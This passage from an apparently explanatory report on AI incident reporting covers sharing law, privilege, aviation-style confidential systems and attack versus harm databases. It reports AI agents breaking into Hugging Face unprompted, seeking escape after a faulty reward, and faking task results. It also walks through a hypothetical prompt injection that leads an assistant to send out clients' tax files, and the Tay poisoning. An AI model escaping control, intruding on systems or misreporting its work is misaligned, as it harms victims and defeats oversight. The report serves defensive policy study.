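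The hardest information to fit under the Act is the explanation of why OpenAI's agents kept looking for a way out. A lawyer could argue that training is a "process" and that a faulty reward helped the agents defeat a control. A court might accept that, but a company deciding what to share in the first week of an incident would be unwise to rely on it. The Act's protection is therefore clearest for the traces of the break-in and much less certain for the cause, which is what other developers most need to know.

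The Act was in force in mid-November 2026, but only until 11 December. It first expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it, then let it lapse again for a few days early in 2026. Congress next extended it to the end of September, and then extended it again in a stopgap funding law. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul had blocked a longer renewal over free speech concerns. Industry groups warned that Gold Eagle would be at risk without the Act.

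The House's defence bill would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. To protect reports of malfunctions, Congress would also have to add them to the list of protected information. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that on 12 November the task force discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents.

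### Lawyers and the missing report

A company can't share findings that nobody wrote down. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than sixty people who handle breaches, including lawyers, insurers and forensic investigators. They found that lawyers often run the response because US law can let a company withhold communications with a lawyer, and work done to prepare for a lawsuit, from the opposing side.

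To preserve that protection, lawyers often tell forensic firms to leave out recommendations or to write no report at all. They may also limit which of the client's employees can read the findings. As a result, the engineers responsible for preventing another breach may never see a full account of what happened. Interviews can show that lawyers do this and why, but not how often it has led to another breach.

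The lawyers' fear is realistic. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give the customers suing it a forensic report on the bank's 2019 breach. AI developers have at least as much reason to worry, because a written finding that "our reward taught the model to do this" would be valuable to a plaintiff. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery. People don't always do what they say in surveys, but this result is consistent with what the lawyers in the breach study do.

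### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System earns reports

The Aviation Safety Reporting System addresses the same fear by sharing lessons without identifying who reported them. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA a report of something that went wrong. NASA's analysts may call with questions, then remove the name and other identifying details. NASA date-stamps the slip that carried the name and returns it, so the reporter can show that the report was on time. The analysts alert the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and others to urgent hazards. NASA publishes lessons in a monthly newsletter and puts the anonymised reports in a searchable database.

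The limited immunity that pilots gain by reporting covers only the penalty. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule.

According to Wei and Heim, the system has received more than two million reports. They credit its success partly to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early. Only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies joined the railroad version, also run by NASA, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. A trusted operator and a promise of confidentiality are evidently not enough to make such a system succeed.

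Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, because developers compete fiercely, guard details of their training and have almost no unions to help run such a scheme. Reports would also be hard to keep anonymous. Thousands of pilots might have missed the same runway sign, but only a handful of companies could have filed a report about a new flagship model, and competitors might guess which one did. NASA-style analysts could combine similar reports from several developers before publishing, although other developers would then learn from them later.

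The closest proposal for AI is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which a group of technology companies put forward in August 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites the aviation system as a precedent and describes confidential reports of incidents and near misses, analysed to learn from them rather than assign blame. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report cases such as an AI system breaking into another organisation's systems, or continuing to probe a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission. Both descriptions apply whether or not a person was behind the incident.

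Cybersecurity Dive reports that SAFE's draft deadlines are 72 hours to warn customers of a credible data exposure, four business days to inform the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary report. SAFE's weakness is that a private exchange can't waive a government fine or block a lawsuit. The exchange would also lack OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose agents had recently attacked outsiders, because neither was a member of the alliance behind it.

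### Voluntary learning or compulsory reporting?

Wei and Heim's comparison of nine US industries supports having more than one reporting system. A regulator can require reports of serious harm, while a separate body with no power to punish collects voluntary reports of near misses. Near misses are far more common than disasters. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and less than 1 percent caused major harm.

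Compulsory reporting can also reduce harm directly. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari, who found that laws requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by about 10 percent on average. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there didn't report thefts even when the thief had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole saw complaints about data breaches fall by 13.1 percent. A law on AI incidents would need similarly careful wording, or developers may interpret the definition to exclude their worst incidents. Wei and Heim also suggest reporting in stages, with a short notice soon after discovery and an explanation of the cause later.

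*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a much stricter arrangement. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident. The developer would have 24 hours to tell a government agency, which could coordinate emergency containment, examine the model and its documents, and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

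This definition is useful on the first day of an incident because applying it doesn't require knowing whether there was an attacker. For example, if a developer has claimed that its agent can't leave a test environment, any escape weakens that claim. But the proposal covers only publicly released models, and the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was unreleased. Ortega says it could be extended to models that developers use internally, and that extension now seems essential.

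The same agency would also investigate incidents and impose remedies, whereas US aviation gives those jobs to separate bodies. Staff might report promptly, as the law requires, but say as little as possible about how the failure happened. Ortega's regime therefore suits the few incidents that could kill many people, where a day's delay is dangerous. For everyday failures, a confidential system would probably produce more useful accounts.

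### One incident, five audiences

Suppose a developer sells an AI assistant to accountants. A criminal sends one accountant a document with hidden instructions, and the assistant forwards clients' tax files to an outside address. The developer's investigators find that training had rewarded the assistant for finishing tasks without asking for confirmation. An alarm for large file transfers had also failed because it did not cover transfers made under a customer's login. This is a mixed-cause incident, since the theft could not have happened without both the criminal and the flaws.

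The file on this incident contains five kinds of information, which need different audiences. The times below are suggestions.

| Information | First audience and label | Wider release |
|---|---|---|
| Unfixed vulnerability in a document reader made by another company | The reader's maker, AMBER+STRICT | Two weeks after a patch, and normally within 90 days |
| The criminal's accounts and addresses | Police and email providers directly; security teams through an ISAC, GREEN | When the accounts are closed and the police no longer need secrecy |
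| Accountants' conversations with the assistant | Named investigators, RED | Never; publish only how many people were affected and what kinds of data were stolen |
| The cause in training | Training and safety teams at other developers, GREEN with that community named | Once tests support it and customers' assistants have tighter limits, within about six weeks |
| The failed alarm | Customers, AMBER with permission to warn their own clients | Once the replacement has stopped a repeat of the attack |

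The maker of the reader should hear first because only it can write the patch. OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy* takes this approach, preferring private channels and avoiding public bug trackers by default. But other AI products may use the same reader or share the weakness. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* notes that a flaw in one AI system often carries over to others, so a researcher may need to warn a dozen organisations and spend a day or more on forms. The developer could privately send the other organisations a way to limit the risk without describing the flaw.

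When a flaw in training caused the incident, the investigators can disclose that flaw earlier than a security team might expect. A criminal can't change how the developer trains its models, and gains little from learning that a reward was badly designed. The disclosure could help another developer who is about to use a similar reward. The investigators should say how confident they are about the cause, and leave out the inputs that most reliably make the assistant misbehave.

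Customers need to know immediately that the alarm failed, even before the developer understands why, so they can stop the assistant from sending files. The criminal already knows the transfer went through.

If the developer put everything in one document, no single label would work. RED would stop the first engineer at the company that makes the reader from showing the document to the colleagues who would write the patch, and no training team elsewhere would learn about the reward. CLEAR would publish an unfixed vulnerability along with strangers' tax affairs. GREEN would let thousands of security staff read the conversations, while the accountants' clients might hear nothing. Five separate documents avoid these problems and make it easier to use the 2015 Act, which requires companies to remove personal information that they know has no direct connection to the threat.

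Four of the five documents have obvious recipients. The one on training doesn't, because the AI-ISAC doesn't exist yet, the Frontier Model Forum names no category for it, and SAFE is still a draft. Until one of them accepts such reports, the developer can send the document directly to other developers and then publish it, as OpenAI published its account of the goblins.

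## What do attack libraries and harm databases each record?

Once a developer publishes an account of an incident, someone may add it to a public database. Security teams use some of these databases to learn how attackers work, while researchers and governments use others to track the harm AI systems cause. The two kinds of database can describe the same event so differently that it's hard to tell whether there was an attacker.

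The best-known attack library is ATLAS, which the US nonprofit MITRE maintains. It lists techniques that adversaries use against AI systems and illustrates them with case studies. The AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and a repository called AIAAIC record harmful events instead.

### What gets into each collection

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) breaks the attack in each case study into steps and links each step to a technique in its library. Each case study also has an actor, a target, a date and a type, either "Incident" or "Exercise". In an exercise, researchers carry out an attack to show that it works. According to UniSA, an Australian university, ATLAS draws on such demonstrations, academic research and real-world attacks.

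Of the 39 recent case studies numbered 27 to 65, 28 are exercises and 11 are incidents. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is classed as an exercise because only researchers are known to have exploited it.

A case study's type, "incident" or "exercise", is only a rough guide to harm. One "incident" is a malware prototype containing hidden instructions to AI-based malware detectors, but the instructions did not work on the models researchers tested. In one "exercise", 16 real users installed and ran a researcher's doctored add-on for an AI agent within eight hours, although the researcher only used it to warn them. The security company Trend Micro says its case study is based on a real-world attack, but MITRE lists it as an exercise.

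The AI Incident Database groups press articles and other reports about a harmful event under one incident number. Anyone can submit a report, editors review it, and people and software classify the incident. McGregor put the total at 6,173 reports in May 2026, but the number of incidents is much lower because one incident can have dozens of reports.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) covers public disputes about AI systems as well as harmful events. The table omits it because its entries aren't equivalent to those in the other two harm databases. The June 2025 figures come from Bieringer and colleagues' survey of nine databases.

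| | MITRE ATLAS | AI Incident Database | OECD AI Incidents Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | An attack, in steps | A harmful event, with the reports about it | A harmful event |
| What qualifies | Real attacks and research exercises | Alleged harm involving an AI system | Harm that fits the OECD's definition of an incident |
| Sources | Security researchers, companies and the press | Mostly the press | The press and research papers |
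| Main fields | Actor, target, technique used at each step | Developer, deployer, people harmed, type of harm and failure | Who was harmed and how (in the OECD's reporting framework) |
| Size | Case-study numbers had reached 66 by July 2026 | More than 1,000 entries in June 2025 | More than 4,500 entries in June 2025 |

Five of the nine databases that Bieringer and colleagues surveyed relied mostly on public information such as media reports and research papers. Three took direct submissions, and one used anonymous reports. A database that depends on the press will miss a failure that no journalist hears about. If the clinic from the opening example repairs its chatbot and tells only the affected patients, the leak may never appear in any of these databases.

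Journalists also seldom have the logs or training data that would show why a system failed. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, notes that the cause may lie in the data, in a later retraining or in the setting where people used the system, and that the system's behaviour often doesn't show which. A harm database can therefore be right about who was hurt but have very little reliable information about the cause.

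### Tay as an attack and as a harmful chatbot

ATLAS and the AI Incident Database both have an entry for Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that began posting abuse in 2016. MITRE presents the case as a poisoning attack in four steps. Adversaries reached Tay through Twitter, exploited its ability to learn from conversations, skewed its training data with offensive language, and got it to repeat that language to innocent users.

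The AI Incident Database's *Incident 6*, on the chatbot Tay, lists Microsoft as the alleged developer and deployer and Twitter users as the people harmed. Software classified the event as exposure to toxic content, caused mainly by the AI and unintentional. These fields leave out the attackers, although the entry mentions that Tay used Twitter users' input. Some of the 28 attached reports do cover the attackers, such as BBC's *Tay* (2016), which quotes Microsoft's claim of a "coordinated attack". Anyone who downloads only the coded fields could count Tay as a failure without an attacker.

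McGregor, who edited the entry, used Tay as his example of a security incident in a May 2026 talk. The disagreement arises partly because the database has only one field for intent, while the incident involved at least two parties. "Unintentional" fairly describes Microsoft's part, but not the actions of the people who set out to make its chatbot racist.

The ATLAS entry has weaknesses too. An older version, on MITRE's *Case Studies Page*, attributed the attack to "average users of Twitter", but the current text calls them "adversaries". PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, a third-party copy of the entry, lists the actor as "4chan Users". Their involvement was only suspected, but in a database field it looks like an established fact.

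Calling the case "poisoning" also implies that altered training data caused Tay's posts. If Tay mostly repeated what users told it to say, Microsoft would have needed to remove the repeating function, and cleaning the data would have done little. The ATLAS entry describes both mechanisms but doesn't estimate how many posts came from each.

Microsoft also helped write the threat matrix that grew into ATLAS, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems*. Microsoft built Tay, so it contributed to a project that describes its own chatbot as the target of an attack. That is a reason to read other accounts as well, though it doesn't make the description wrong.

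The ATLAS entry is more useful to a developer planning a chatbot that learns from strangers, because it shows how strangers can exploit that design. Someone studying Microsoft's conduct would learn more from the AI Incident Database, whose attached reports include Microsoft's apology, criticism of the design and coverage of Tay's brief return. Tay's failure is probably best described as having a mixed cause, but neither entry has a field for that.

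### Should attacks have their own reporting system?

The OECD is developing a common framework for reporting AI incidents, and the standards bodies ETSI and ISO are considering building on it. Bieringer and colleagues count 29 fields in the framework, including who was harmed and how. None covers the attacker or their ability to exploit a weakness.

*When it comes to AI incidents* uses a facial recognition example to explain why security teams need more information. If a system fails to recognise people with certain features as human, investigators need to know whom this affects and how. But people might also change their features on purpose to avoid detection by a home security camera. The manufacturer then needs to know how easily they can do this, how many people know the trick, how common the camera is, and whether other products share its parts. Without these facts, the manufacturer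 can't judge whether a public warning would protect more customers than it endangers.

The same fields would only clutter a report of an ordinary accident, so the article offers two remedies. The OECD could explicitly leave security incidents to a separate reporting process, or it could add extra fields for them alone. Under either option, the article calls for a clear path for reclassifying a "safety incident" as a "security incident", because people often don't know at first whether an event reveals an exploitable weakness.

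Adding security fields to a single reporting system seems better than running two separate systems, which would force the clinic to choose a label on the first day, when it knows least. The clinic could instead report the leak immediately and fill in the security fields only if it found signs of an intruder. The operator would have to restrict who can read those fields. It would also help if the attack label could be removed when investigators found no attacker.

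Bieringer and colleagues go further in their position paper, first released in 2024, and argue that neither existing approach transfers to AI security. The article and the paper share authors, so their agreement is not independent support. The paper's objection to harm reporting is largely the same as the article's, but its objections to ordinary cybersecurity reporting are different:

- Security researchers can usually inspect the faulty part of a publicly available program, whereas AI developers often keep their models and data secret. Outsiders may be unable to reproduce an attack.
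- One software bug can have one entry and one repair. An attack on a model may work through countless different inputs, and a reporting process that takes weeks of staff time for each would soon be overwhelmed.
- The same model may do very different jobs. Confusing red with green is dangerous in a self-driving car and fairly harmless at a supermarket checkout that sorts apples.

They therefore want reports to focus on which known weaknesses attackers actually exploit. They also suggest that organisations collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, so that developers can prepare for many at once. This would save work, but batches are too slow for an attack that is still hurting people. Urgent cases would need a separate channel.

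MITRE was developing a scheme for sharing AI incidents when Bieringer and colleagues wrote, and they described it as the only one focused on AI security. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE has made ATLAS easier to contribute to and now updates it monthly. Its first Rapid Response Report introduced a faster way to analyse new incidents. ATLAS labels techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realized, which helps defenders separate attacks that have happened from those that researchers think are possible. Two of its case studies, on stolen access to AI models and on fake identity checks, link to the matching entries in the AI Incident Database.

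These improvements mostly help people who already know they are dealing with an attack. Links between the databases begin to provide the path called for in the OECD article, but a clinic with an unexplained leak can't tell from them when to move its report from one system to the other.

### Where an agent's own break-in belongs

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. This would count as an accident under McGregor's three groups, because no person intended the harm and the agents' own AI system was not the target. But Hugging Face needed the details found in a security report, such as the stolen credentials and the route the agents took. An entry that listed only the developer, the victim and the damage would not help another company check whether agents had entered its systems the same way.

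ATLAS could hold that information, since its fields for actor, target and technique could describe an agent as well as a person. Its definitions would need to change, because they describe each attack stage by what "the adversary" is trying to do. The case studies numbered up to 66 include several in which people manipulate AI agents, but none in which an agent starts a break-in unprompted. MITRE had little time to add the Hugging Face case to its July release, which came out about ten days after OpenAI disclosed its role.

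The simplest solution would be to record such a break-in as a harmful event and add the security fields. An entry should include those fields if somebody could use the same route on purpose. This rule would cover both the clinic's software fault and the Hugging Face case, without recording an attacker who didn't exist.

METR's list of 44 agent incidents includes behaviour that could be missing from both kinds of database. If an agent fakes the result of a task and its user notices, there is no attacker and perhaps no harm, but the developer has still learned something worrying. METR rates incidents for overreach and deception, so such cases can be compared. A database of press articles would also miss the cases that companies reported privately. Like ATLAS, the list mixes real events with tests.

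### Why the entries can't be counted against each other

These databases can't show what share of AI incidents involve an attacker. Companies could use that figure to divide their staff and money more sensibly between security and the study of spontaneous failures.

The first difficulty is that nobody knows what fraction of each kind of incident a database captures. Suppose one contains 30 attacks and 90 spontaneous failures, so that attacks make up a quarter of its entries. If it captured 30 percent of all attacks and 10 percent of all failures, there were really 100 attacks and 900 failures, and attacks made up 10 percent of incidents. If it captured 5 percent of attacks and 45 percent of failures, there were 600 attacks and 200 failures, and attacks made up 75 percent. In general:

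attacks / failures = (recorded attacks / recorded failures) × (share of failures captured / share of attacks captured)

The last fraction is unknown and probably varies a lot between databases. A company may hide an embarrassing break-in, while thousands of users can post screenshots of a public chatbot's failures.

Comparing one database with another is even less reliable, because they count different things. Many of MITRE's case studies are exercises, and the entries on huntr, a platform where researchers submit security flaws, are flaws that may never have harmed anyone. The result also depends on which databases are compared. In mid-2025 MITRE had 31 case studies and the OECD's monitor had more than 4,500 entries, which would make attacks less than 1 percent of the total. Huntr had more than 1,500 entries and the AI Incident Database had just over 1,000, which would make attacks outnumber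 harmful failures by about three to two. Neither ratio shows how common attacks are. The harm databases also include some attacks, so adding the collections together would count some events twice.

Growth in a database is a poor measure of growth in attacks. ATLAS started with 13 case studies in June 2021, according to MITRE (2021), and its numbering roughly doubled between mid-2025 and July 2026. Much of that increase came from a project in which MITRE and companies such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase helped add more than 20 case studies, some about older events. In January 2026, for example, ATLAS added a demonstration against Claude from October 2024.

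McGregor suggests measuring harm relative to use, as with road accidents per mile travelled. Self-driving cars could cause more accidents in total as companies put more of them on the road, even if each mile became safer. The rate could show whether one kind of harm is becoming more or less common relative to use, if people keep reporting it the same way. It wouldn't by itself show how much of the harm came from attackers.

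To estimate that share, researchers would need every incident from a defined group, published or not, such as all those that ten developers logged in a year. Two people could separately classify each case as an attack, a spontaneous failure, mixed or unknown, and report how often they disagreed. Developers are unlikely to share such records voluntarily. Turri proposes a compulsory repository under US federal oversight, where officials can investigate first-hand reports, and a separate anonymous channel for engineers and whistleblowers. The compulsory reports would support a better estimate, since the anonymous ones would again come only from people who chose to write.
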